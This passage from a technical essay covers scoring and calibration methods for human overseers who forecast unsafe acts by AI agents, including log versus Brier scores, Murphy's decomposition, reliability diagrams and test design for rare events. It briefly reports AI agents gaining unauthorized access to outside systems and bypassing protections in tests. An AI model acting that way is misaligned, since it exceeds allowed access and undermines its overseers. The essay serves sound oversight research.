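An overseer who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, and no number of good forecasts can bring the average back down. Two overseers who each make this mistake once can no longer be compared by their average scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends the penalty as sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and cannot keep betting. An overseer who means 0% literally is claiming that nobody ever needs to check for that outcome. But in practice people write 0% when they mean "very unlikely", or because a form accepts only whole percentages.

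Even a finite penalty can dominate the total score. Suppose two of 100 runs end in an unsafe act. One overseer puts the probability of an unsafe act at 50% for the first of these runs, 0.01% for the second and 2% for each safe run. A colleague forecasts 2% for every run. The first overseer's log scores add up to 11.9, with 9.2 of that coming from the 0.01% forecast. The colleague's add up to 9.8, which is better because lower scores are better, even though the colleague didn't distinguish between any of the runs. Under the Brier score, the first overseer does better, with a total of 1.29 against the colleague's 1.96.

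Evaluators usually deal with this by limiting how extreme a scored forecast can be. Decision Science News' *Score with scoring rules* (2009) reports that Robert Winkler, in experiments published in 1971, treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating the penalty. This caps the log score at 6.9. A member of a later forecasting project commented there that the project treated 0% as 0.5%, and that using 0.1% instead didn't change its overall results much. In the example above, a lower limit of 0.1% reduces the first overseer's total to 9.6, just enough to beat the colleague. The limit can change who wins, so the evaluator has to set it before seeing any results.

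A limit on scored forecasts doesn't give overseers a reason to lie, provided that the evaluator applies it after they report. If the lower limit is 0.1%, an overseer who believes the probability is 0.02% can still get the best available expected score by reporting 0.02%, which is scored as 0.1%. The rule is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper, because a report of 0.05% would get the same score. The limit should therefore be well below any probability at which the organisation would act differently. If the organisation reviews every run with a chance above 0.2%, scoring everything below 0.5% as 0.5% would hide the errors that matter most to it.

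### Scoring rules as mixtures of action thresholds

How much an evaluator should care about the difference between 1% and 0.1% depends on what someone will do with the forecast. Scoring rules have an exact connection to such decisions.

In the earlier example, a pause takes the team ten minutes and an undetected bypass loses it five hours, so the action threshold is one in thirty. A needless pause wastes ten minutes. A missed bypass wastes 290, since a pause would have taken ten of the 300 anyway. Dividing both by 300 gives losses of 1/30 and 29/30. In general, at an action threshold of c, the loss is c for a needless pause and 1 − c for a missed act, in units that depend on how much is at stake.

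An evaluator who knew the threshold could grade overseers by adding up these losses. That rule is proper, because an honest forecast leads to the best decision given the overseer's beliefs. But it isn't strictly proper, because forecasts that lead to the same decision receive the same grade. With a threshold of one in thirty, forecasts of 4% and 90% would both lead to a pause.

Now suppose that nobody knows the threshold, and the evaluator adds up the losses for every possible threshold between 0 and 1, giving each the same weight. If the act happens, a forecast of q leads to a miss at every threshold above q, and the total loss is

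∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.

If the act doesn't happen, the forecast leads to a needless pause at every threshold below q, and the total is

∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2.

These are half the Brier score. If the evaluator instead weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and 1, the two integrals become −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the log score.

Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of this kind. Buja and colleagues give a short proof that every such total is proper. An honest forecast minimises the expected loss at each threshold, so it also minimises any weighted total of those losses. The rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

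The Brier score gives thresholds between 10% and 50% about 44 times as much weight as thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. The log score gives the two ranges about the same weight. As Levinstein explains, the Brier score suits someone who expects to face a decision whose threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An oversight team is rarely in that position. If pausing the agent does far less harm than an unsafe act, the team's thresholds will all be low.

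Levinstein also gives a reason not to use the log score for forecasts very close to zero. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire next year at 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, but chances of one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same decisions. If the fire happens, the log scores of those last two forecasts still differ by 2.3, as much as the scores of 1% and 0.1% do. Limiting reports removes this problem, because cutting off forecasts at 0.1% is equivalent to giving no weight to thresholds below 0.1%.

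Buja and colleagues propose designing a scoring rule around the threshold of interest. They weight each threshold c in proportion to c<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − c)<sup>β−1</sup>, choosing α and β so that α/(α + β) equals the threshold of interest. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. For a threshold of one in thirty, an evaluator could use α = 1 and β = 29, which puts 95% of the weight on thresholds below 10%, compared with 10% under the Brier score. Buja and colleagues recommend spreading the weight over a range of thresholds because people seldom know precisely how bad their mistakes would be.

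A tailored scoring rule suits a team that has decided how much each kind of error matters. But other teams will find the scores hard to interpret, and the ranking of overseers may change if the team later moves its threshold. A team that cares about only one threshold can use net benefit, a measure from clinical prediction that belongs under the topic of setting thresholds.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

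Studies of AI monitors usually report how many runs a monitor classified correctly or how well it ranked them. Both measures are useful for some purposes, but neither can replace a strictly proper score.

Accuracy is the share of runs for which the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Suppose 11 of 200 runs are unsafe. One overseer forecasts a 45% chance of unsafe behavior for 20 runs, nine of which are unsafe, and 1% for the other 180, two of which are unsafe. Another forecasts 0% for every run. Both have an accuracy of 94.5% because neither forecast above 50%, although the first overseer put nine of the 11 unsafe runs in a group of 20. Their Brier scores are 0.035 and 0.055. Buja and colleagues show that accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, so an overseer who believes the risk is 10% can report anything from 0% to 49% without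 changing their expected accuracy.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe runs that the overseer flagged. It equals

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe runs flagged, FP the number of safe runs flagged and FN the number of unsafe runs missed. Unlike accuracy, it can reward overseers for lying. Suppose that an overseer correctly believes that ten runs each have a 40% chance of ending in an unsafe act and that the other 90 are safe, and that four of the ten do turn out to be unsafe. If the evaluator counts forecasts above 50% as flags, the honest overseer flags nothing and has an F1 of 0. By reporting 51% for the ten runs, the overseer would flag all of them and raise F1 to 8/14, or 0.57. The Brier score would get slightly worse, as it should.

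Lowering the cut-off to 30% would fix this example, but overseers could then raise their scores by moving other forecasts across the new cut-off. F1 would also score forecasts of 31% and 99% the same.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen safe one, so it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Suppose one overseer correctly gives some runs a 20% probability of being unsafe, others 5% and the rest 1%, while a second overseer gives the same runs 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Their AUCs are identical. But with an action threshold of one in thirty, the team would pause every run in the top two groups if it used the first overseer's forecasts, and none if it used the second's. An evaluator can use AUC to check whether someone notices which runs are more dangerous, which is useful when a team will review a fixed number of runs a day in order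 of risk. The team can't use it to estimate how many runs will be unsafe.

Ferro and Stephenson (2011) note in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that traditional measures for yes-or-no forecasts degenerate to trivial values as events become rarer. The extreme dependency score, an earlier measure designed to avoid this, is easy to hedge and depends on the base rate.

### Brier or log for rare acts

Forecasters have argued for decades about which strictly proper score to use. Supporters of the log score often appeal to locality, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to what actually happened. Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, proper local scores for continuous quantities must be logarithmic, and *Who has the best probabilities?* states the corresponding result for events with more than two outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery consider the principle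 open to debate, since atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that give credit for a near miss. The argument matters little for overseers, because when an event can only happen or not happen, the probability of one outcome fixes that of the other, and so every score is local.

A better argument for the log score is that it treats forecasts made in stages consistently. Suppose an overseer gives an agent a 20% chance of reaching a protected file and, if it does, a 5% chance of bypassing the lock. Together these imply a 1% chance of a bypass. If the agent reaches the file and bypasses the lock, the two log scores are 1.6 and 3.0, which add up to 4.6, the same as the score for a single forecast of 1%. The Brier scores for the two stages add up to 1.54, compared with 0.98 for the single forecast. According to *Who has the best probabilities?*, this consistency with conditional probability is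 what makes the log score natural. It is convenient in agent oversight because one overseer may forecast step by step while another forecasts the whole run.

The difference between two overseers' log scores also measures how strongly the outcomes favour one over the other. In the example of 200 runs with one unsafe act, the totals for the 1% and 0.1% overseers differ by 0.50, so the outcomes were e<sup>0.50</sup>, or about 1.65, times as probable under the first overseer's forecasts as under the second's. An evaluator who started out undecided between the two should now favour the first by odds of about 1.65 to 1, which is weak evidence.

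Winkler argued that only a logarithmic payoff can both keep assessors honest and serve to evaluate them, because the assessor and the person using the forecasts face different situations. Schervish's result suggests that this requirement is too strict. Someone whose decision thresholds fall in a known range can evaluate overseers by the losses that decisions based on their forecasts would produce, and the resulting proper score needn't be logarithmic.

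A guide to forecast verification hosted by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, raises another problem with the Brier score. Squared-error scores harshly penalise forecasting an event too often, but doing so deliberately may be justified when a missed event would be very harmful, as with fog at an airport. The guide suggests that a measure such as the hit rate may be more useful in these cases. When forecasts are probabilities, it is better to keep them honest and lower the threshold for acting. An overseer who believes 5% but reports 30% to make sure somebody pauses the run will mislead anyone who later uses the number for a different decision.

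The Brier score's great advantage is that a few errors can't ruin it, which matters when labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the labeller made 51 mistakes in 1,000 runs, 49 of them false flags, and the Brier score still put the perfect overseer ahead of a colleague who always forecast the labelled rate of 6.7%. The log score, with forecasts limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, reverses that ranking. The perfect overseer scores 0.353 and the colleague 0.246 (lower is better), even though the colleague never looked at a transcript. If a second reader removes the 49 false flags, the perfect overseer's score falls to 0.015, compared with 0.090 for a colleague who always forecasts the new labelled rate of 1.8%.

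Buja and colleagues also warn that the log score's heavy emphasis on extreme thresholds can lead to poor decisions at both ends of the scale. Their evidence comes from fitting simple statistical models, which may have to sacrifice accuracy in one range to gain it in another. This matters if an evaluator uses the score to train a model or recalibrate overseers' forecasts, but less so if the evaluator uses it only to grade existing forecasts.

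Either score can also mislead if overseers forecast different runs. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) lists missing forecasts for some regions as a common difficulty in earthquake forecasting. If overseers are allowed to skip runs, they can improve their average score by skipping the uncertain ones. The simplest remedy is to enter a base-rate forecast, fixed in advance, for each skipped run.

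For rare unsafe acts with carefully checked labels, the log score is the better default, because oversight teams usually act at low probabilities. The evaluator should limit scored forecasts to a range announced in advance, with a lower limit no more than about a tenth of the lowest action threshold. For a threshold of one in thirty, that is about 0.3%, so overseers should be able to enter fractions of a percent. The evaluator should also report the Brier score, partly because it separates easily into calibration and resolution. If the two scores rank overseers differently, the cause will often be a few unsafe acts that followed very low forecasts, and someone should reread those transcripts before deciding who forecasts better. If the labels can't be checked carefully, the Brier score should be the main score.

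## Separating calibration from resolution

An overseer can score badly because of poor calibration, meaning their probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen, or because of poor resolution, meaning they can't tell which runs are dangerous. Simple arithmetic can correct poor calibration but not poor resolution. The Brier score combines the two, but an evaluator can separate them.

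### Three overseers and 1,000 runs

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs end in an unsafe act, so the base rate is 2%. Overseer A forecasts 2% for every run. Overseer B forecasts 20% for 60 runs, 12 of which are unsafe, and 0.85% for the other 940, eight of which are unsafe. Overseer C picks out the same 60 runs as B but forecasts 60% for them and 5% for the rest.

C has the worst Brier score at 0.0288, compared with 0.0175 for B and 0.0196 for A, who may not have opened a transcript. But if the team can review only 60 runs, it will find 12 of the 20 unsafe ones by using C's forecasts to choose which to review. A's forecasts give no reason to choose one run over another, so the team would find about one unsafe run using them.

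Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts that explain this result. Put all the runs that received the same forecast into one group. Let n<sub>k</sub> be the number of runs in group k, f<sub>k</sub> their forecast and o<sub>k</sub> the share of them that ended in an unsafe act. If N is the total number of runs and ō is the base rate, then

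Brier score = (1/N) Σ n<sub>k</sub>(f<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>)² − (1/N) Σ n<sub>k</sub>(o<sub>k</sub> − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the overseer's forecast for each group and how often the act happened in that group. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", even though a high value means the forecasts are unreliable.

The second term is resolution, which measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the base rate. The formula subtracts it, so more resolution means a better score. The forecasts affect resolution only by determining which runs are grouped together, so B and C have the same resolution.

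The last term, uncertainty, is the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. It is the same for everyone who forecasts the same runs, and here it equals 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

For C, the calibration error is

0.06 × (0.60 − 0.20)² + 0.94 × (0.05 − 0.0085)² = 0.0112.

Most of that comes from the 60 runs that C was right to worry about.

| Overseer | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
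|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.01960 | 0.01960 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00000 | 0.00207 | 0.01960 | 0.01753 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.01122 | 0.00207 | 0.01960 | 0.02875 | 0.78 |

B's resolution is about a tenth of the maximum, 0.0196, which an overseer would reach only by separating all the unsafe runs from all the safe ones. B missed eight unsafe runs and put 48 safe ones in the high-risk group.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to calculate these terms. The method replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its group, then scores the corrected forecasts. Calibration error is how much the correction improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate. C's corrected score is 0.01753, so C's calibration error is 0.01122.

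This method works for any score. With the log score, A gets 0.098, B 0.076 and C 0.122. Correcting C's forecasts would again give C the same score as B.

Resolution is similar to discrimination but not identical. An overseer who swapped B's two forecasts, giving 0.85% to B's 60 runs and 20% to the other 940, would have the same resolution as B but an AUC of 0.22. Resolution in Murphy's formula measures how much the outcome rates differ between the groups, even if the overseer has the groups in the wrong order.

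### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts an overseer's forecasts using a rule learned from that overseer's past results. If a manager reads C's 60% as 20% and C's 5% as 0.85%, C's forecasts become as good as B's. No such rule can help A, who forecasts 2% for all 1,000 runs, because changing 2% to any other number for every run makes A's score worse. A needs more information about the runs, which could come from access to the tool results or more time to read them.

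The same human forecasters can have either poor calibration or poor resolution. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of new trials for the chance that their trial would succeed on its main measure and the chance that it would finish on time. On the main measure, the Brier score was 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. But the AUC was 0.76 and the calibration error was 0.064, so correcting the calibration would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.19.

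The investigators knew much less about their schedules. On average they gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% of the trials did. The Brier score was 0.52 and the AUC was 0.55. Removing the calibration error of 0.406 would leave a score of about 0.11, roughly what a constant forecast of 13% would have scored. Each investigator forecast a single trial, so these results describe investigators as a group. Only 17% of those invited took part.

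#### Calibration in the large

The simplest check is to add up an overseer's forecasts and compare the total with the number of unsafe acts. Statisticians call agreement between the two "calibration in the large". C's forecasts add up to 83 unsafe acts, but 20 happened, so the ratio of observed to expected acts is 0.24. A ratio below 1 means the overseer overestimates the risk, and a ratio above 1 means they underestimate it.

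A forecaster can fail this check and still rank cases very well. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model. Its Brier and log scores improved, and its AUC stayed the same because the correction preserved the order of the forecasts. But its accuracy and F1 got much worse at the 10% threshold that doctors often use, so an evaluator who relied on those two measures would have rejected the recalibrated model.

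#### Calibration slope

Errors can also cancel out in the total. Suppose an overseer gives 30% to each of B's 60 runs and 0.2% to each of the others. These forecasts add up to 19.9, which is almost exactly right, but they are too high for the risky runs and too low for the rest.

The calibration slope detects this. It comes from a logistic regression, which fits

log-odds of an unsafe act = a + b × log-odds of the forecast,

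where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope b should be 1. The overseer who forecasts 30% and 0.2% has a slope of 0.63, which means that the forecasts are too extreme. One who gives the same groups 5% and 1.8% also gets the total right but has a slope of 3.2, because those forecasts are too close together.

Fixing b at 1 and fitting only a gives the calibration intercept, another measure of whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. It should be 0, and for C it is −1.8. C's slope is 1.01, so the spread of C's forecasts is about right on this scale, even though the 60% looks like overconfidence. C's odds are about six times too high in both groups, so the manager can correct them by dividing by six. For the 60% forecasts, odds of 1.5 become 0.25, which is a probability of 20%.

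*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model that needed both corrections when researchers tested it on 4,888 Austrian patients. Its intercept was −1.04, so it overestimated the risk, and its slope was 0.63, so its estimates were also too extreme.

#### How far to trust a correction

Even 1,000 runs support only a rough correction when just 20 are unsafe. C's high-risk group had 12 unsafe acts in 60 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 32%, and the other group's between 0.4% and 1.7%. C's forecasts are clearly too high, but these ranges are too wide to justify dividing the odds by exactly six.

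For a detailed calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At a base rate of 2%, collecting 200 unsafe cases would take about 10,000 runs, unless the evaluator adds unsafe runs to the test. In small samples, they consider it defensible to estimate only the intercept and slope. With 20 unsafe acts, I would correct the intercept, and correct the slope only if it was far from 1.

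The evaluator should fit the correction on one batch of runs and score it on another, since a correction always looks good on the outcomes used to fit it. The correction may also be wrong for a new version of the agent. If the manager is already dividing C's odds by six, telling C to give lower numbers would correct the same error twice.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of unsafe acts against the forecast. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. B has two points on it, at 0.85% and 20%, and A has one, at 2%. C's points are far below the diagonal, because unsafe acts happened in 20% of the runs that C rated at 60% and 0.85% of those that C rated at 5%.

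The diagram shows both of Murphy's measures. Calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of runs, so the evaluator should show that number. For rare acts, I would put both axes on a log-odds scale, because ordinary axes squeeze nearly all the forecasts into one corner. On that scale, C's two points are about the same distance below the diagonal.

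#### How binning distorts the picture

If overseers use only a few different numbers, the evaluator can plot one point for each. Otherwise, evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, and plot one point per bin. Binning can hide serious errors in forecasts of rare acts.

Suppose an overseer gives 900 runs a 1% chance of being unsafe and 100 runs a 9% chance, and 2% of each group turn out to be unsafe. The overseer is wrong about both groups and can't tell unsafe runs from safe ones. But all 1,000 forecasts fall in the lowest of ten equal bins, where the average forecast is 1.8% and the observed frequency is 2%, so the reliability diagram has a single point almost on the diagonal.

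Very narrow bins inflate both resolution and calibration error. If every forecast gets its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum of 0.0196, even if the overseer chose the forecasts at random, and the calibration error equals the Brier score.

Small changes in the bins can also change the results. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and got drastically different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike at about 25% that disappeared when they used a better method.

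Murphy's three terms also fail to add up to the Brier score when forecasts within a bin differ, as Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. In 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the sum was up to 25% too high with few bins. Their method includes the correction in resolution, but Siegert's includes it in calibration error. Two evaluators could therefore report different calibration errors for the same overseer, so each should state which method they used.

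#### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by assuming only that unsafe acts should not become less frequent as the forecast rises. Their method, CORP, sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each in its own group. Whenever unsafe acts are more frequent in one group than in the next group up, it merges the two and takes their average. It stops when the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

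Suppose an overseer forecasts 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% for six runs, and only the runs at 5% and 40% are unsafe. The frequencies start as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The 1 at 5% is higher than the 0 at 10%, so the method merges those two runs and gives both a frequency of ½. That is still higher than the 0 at 20%, so it merges all three runs and gives each a frequency of ⅓. The final frequencies are 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1.

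The last value shows that the method can't make up for a tiny sample, since one unsafe run forecast at 40% doesn't mean that 40% forecasts should be 100%. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to the diagram to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could differ from the diagonal by chance. For instance, if B's 20% forecasts are right, 60 runs will contain between 6 and 18 unsafe acts about 97% of the time. The bands assume that the runs are independent or at least interchangeable.

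The merged frequencies are also the corrected forecasts in Siegert's calculation, which measures calibration error and discrimination without requiring a choice of bins. If observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as they do for B and C, the Brier score results match Murphy's. An overseer who gets the order backwards receives no credit for discrimination.

The rain forecasts include a real counterpart to overseer C. The European weather centre's forecasts, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast of the observed frequency would have scored. A simple method based on past rainfall scored 0.234. Yet the European forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones better, with a discrimination term of 0.044 against the simple method's 0.032. If both had been recalibrated on the same days, the European forecasts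 would have scored 0.200 and the simple method 0.212.

### Skill scores

When the baseline for the Brier skill score is the base rate in the test, Murphy's formula gives

skill = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty.

A has a skill score of 0, B has 10.6% and C has −47%. An overseer with a negative score can still know something about what the agent will do. Dividing resolution alone by uncertainty gives the skill the overseer would have after perfect recalibration, which for C is also 10.6%. I would report both figures, since the difference between them is the skill that recalibration could recover.

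This baseline relies on hindsight, because nobody knew before the test that exactly 2% of runs would be unsafe. Setting the baseline in advance from a poor guess about the base rate can make every overseer look better. If the evaluator had fixed it at 5%, for example, the baseline would have scored 0.0205 and B's skill would have been 14.5%.

The base rate can also be too easy to beat. Siegert measured the resolution of forecasts of European summer temperatures, first against the long-run average and then against a forecast based on the previous summer. The measured resolution fell by almost half with the second baseline, which accounted for the warming trend.

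The same could happen with overseers. Suppose B's 60 high-risk runs were the ones in which the agent had administrator rights. A rule that gave those runs 20% and all others 0.85% would match B's score without anyone reading a transcript, so B's skill relative to that rule would be zero. The evaluator should therefore also compare overseers with a baseline that uses whatever the team knows before a run starts, such as the model, the type of task and the agent's permissions.

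### Keeping the measures apart for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI agents' confidence in their own work. Agents built on 15 models completed tasks and then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were of having succeeded. The paper separately reports calibration (one minus the average absolute gap between confidence and success rate across bins), discrimination (the AUC), and one minus the Brier score.

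Recent models were better calibrated on both of the study's benchmarks. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, discrimination generally improved too. On GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, discrimination didn't improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. The newer models' confidence on GAIA was closer to their overall success rate, but it was no more useful for identifying which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that evaluators must track calibration and discrimination separately.

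They illustrate the difference with an imaginary code-reviewing agent that has the same fault as overseer A. It gives every review about 70% confidence, and about 70% of its reviews are right. They compare it with an agent that gives 95% confidence to correct reviews and 30% to incorrect ones. The second agent has a far better Brier score, 0.029 against 0.21, because its discrimination is perfect. It is less well calibrated than the first, because all its 95% reviews are right and none of its 30% reviews are, although they describe both its calibration and its discrimination as good.

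The same three measures would work for human overseers. A would score 1.00 for calibration and 0.50 for discrimination, B would score 1.00 and 0.78, and C would score 0.94 and 0.78. These two scores together identify each overseer's problem. The third measure would make all three look excellent, with scores of 0.980 for A, 0.982 for B and 0.971 for C.

Rabanser and colleagues use only that third measure in their overall score for predictability. This is a weakness, because the Brier score includes an uncertainty term that depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence would get 0.75. One that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% would get 0.91, although neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. A skill score would give both agents zero.

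### What the failures look like in a team

In a team with blanket alarm, nearly every forecast is too high. The ratio of observed to expected acts is well below 1, and most forecasts exceed the action threshold. With a threshold of one in thirty, C's forecasts would pause all 1,000 runs, while B's would pause 60. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of heart disease risk with nearly equal AUCs (0.771 and 0.776). At a threshold of 20%, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206.

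Whether recalibration helps an alarmed team depends on its AUC. If the AUC is good, as it is for C, the manager can correct the forecasts and show the overseers how often their 60% forecasts come true. If everyone says 30% about every run, a correction will only make their forecasts like A's. Those overseers need better evidence, or a more experienced colleague to show them what to look for.

Blanket reassurance is harder to notice. An overseer who gives every run a 0.1% chance of an unsafe act has a Brier score of 0.0200, barely worse than A's 0.0196. The problem is much clearer in the total, because the forecasts add up to one unsafe act and there were 20. It also shows in the log score, which is 0.139 against A's 0.098. Such an overseer may not know the base rate, so the manager should start by telling them. Some overseers whose forecasts are too low can still tell riskier runs from safer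 ones. One who gives 2% to B's 60 runs and 0.1% to the rest has as much resolution as B, and multiplying their odds by about ten would bring their forecasts close to B's.

When forecasts bunch at 50%, overseers may be using the number to mean "I don't know". Benjamin and colleagues found a spike at 50% for every outcome they asked about. If an overseer gives 50% to 100 runs they can't judge, and two of those runs are unsafe, these forecasts alone add 0.023 to the calibration error, which is more than the entire Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

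An overseer who has learned nothing from a transcript should forecast the base rate for runs of that kind. The forecasting form could show this number and include a separate "cannot judge" box. Recalibration can lower every 50% forecast to 2%, but it can't distinguish overseers who had no idea from those who were worried and didn't want to commit to a number.

Rounding is a milder form of the same problem. For each outcome, at least 94% of the forecasts that Benjamin and colleagues collected were multiples of five. If B rounded 0.85% up to 5%, the extra calibration error would cancel more than three quarters of B's advantage over A. A form that lists odds from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 would discourage such rounding.

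A manager should measure the direction of the error before trying to correct it. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined more than 1,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts and found high discrimination and calibration. An article in Policy Options explains that the small remaining errors were mostly underconfidence, and that an agency could reduce them by remapping the forecasts. Warning these analysts about overconfidence would probably have made their underconfidence worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* makes this criticism of analyst training, which focuses heavily on overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence.

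The manager should also check each overseer separately where there are enough runs. If an alarmist and an optimist each forecast half the runs, their combined total can be right even though neither can be trusted alone. Telling both to be more cautious would help the optimist but make the alarmist worse.

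## Building a fair test when unsafe acts are rare

An evaluator who tests overseers on an ordinary week of agent runs may collect hundreds of forecasts and not one unsafe act. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would all be safe with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%, so a rate of about 1% is still plausible after 300 safe runs. In general, if all n runs are safe, any rate up to about 3/n is plausible. The evaluator also can't tell from such a week who would have noticed a dangerous run, because the overseer who forecasts the lowest risk gets the best score regardless of skill.

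The most serious acts are much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The company scanned about 481 million internal transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Beyond the four incidents the company already knew about, the search found no others as severe, so an overseer could read transcripts for a whole career without seeing one.

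### How many unsafe runs it takes

Overseer B from the earlier example gave 20% to 60 of 1,000 runs and 0.85% to the rest, and those 60 included 12 of the 20 unsafe runs. Suppose overseer D also gives 20% to 60 of the same 1,000 runs and 0.85% to the rest, but D's 60 include only nine unsafe runs. B's better result could be luck.

The evaluator should subtract one overseer's score from the other's on each run. Only runs where B and D gave different forecasts affect the comparison, because identical forecasts get the same score. Suppose B alone gave the high forecast to five unsafe runs and 18 safe ones, while D alone gave it to two unsafe runs and 21 safe ones. Under the log score, the high forecast scores ln(0.20/0.0085) = 3.16 more than the low one on an unsafe run and 0.21 less on a safe run. B gave the high forecast to three more unsafe runs and three fewer safe ones than D, so B's total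 advantage is 3 × 3.16 + 3 × 0.21 = 10.1, or 0.0101 per run.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the usual test for such a difference, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = √n × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences).

A t beyond about 2 in either direction would rarely arise by chance. Here the standard deviation is 0.267, so t is 1.2. Two equally good overseers would differ by at least this much in about 23% of tests. Over 97% of the variation comes from the seven unsafe runs on which B and D disagreed, so adding safe runs alone would barely help.

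The evaluator would need about 5,500 runs, including about 110 unsafe ones, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. At ten minutes a transcript, each overseer would spend more than 900 hours reading. The same 20 unsafe runs are enough for a cruder comparison, which shows that B is better than overseer A, who gave every run a 2% chance of being unsafe (t = 2.6).

If B and D got different runs, the evaluator would need nearly seven times as many runs per overseer, because differences in difficulty between runs would no longer cancel out.

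Lerch and colleagues also give a reason to use the log score for these comparisons. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson limits how often any test can detect this, and a test based on the log score comes close to that limit. In most of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, scores that gave extra weight to extreme events did no better than ordinary ones.

#### Resampling tasks

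These calculations assume independent runs, but runs of the same task are correlated. An overseer who understands why a task might lead the agent to act unsafely will forecast well on all of that task's runs. If the test has 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and the score differences within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 runs contain about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or 149, independent ones.

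A bootstrap over tasks accounts for this. The evaluator draws 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task drawn. They calculate the average score difference between the two overseers and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give an interval for the true difference. Drawing single transcripts instead would make the interval much too narrow.

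If all the unsafe runs come from three of the 50 tasks, about 5% of the bootstrap samples will contain no unsafe runs. No statistical method can fix such a test, so the evaluator needs more tasks in which the agent misbehaves.

Real incidents cluster by shared environment or fault. All four incidents Anthropic found happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the agent to the internet. The nine unsafe runs of Claude Mythos 5 among AISI's 43 came from a test in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Nine transcripts from such a test are good evidence about that situation but say little about others. Where several tasks share an environment or a fault, the evaluator should resample the environments.

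### Enriched test sets

The evaluator can collect unsafe runs from incident files, past evaluations and reruns of risky prefixes, and mix them with a sample of safe runs. This avoids having to read 5,500 transcripts to see 110 unsafe acts. For the comparison of B and D, 110 unsafe runs and 1,000 safe ones would give a 78% chance of detecting the difference, with a fifth of the reading.

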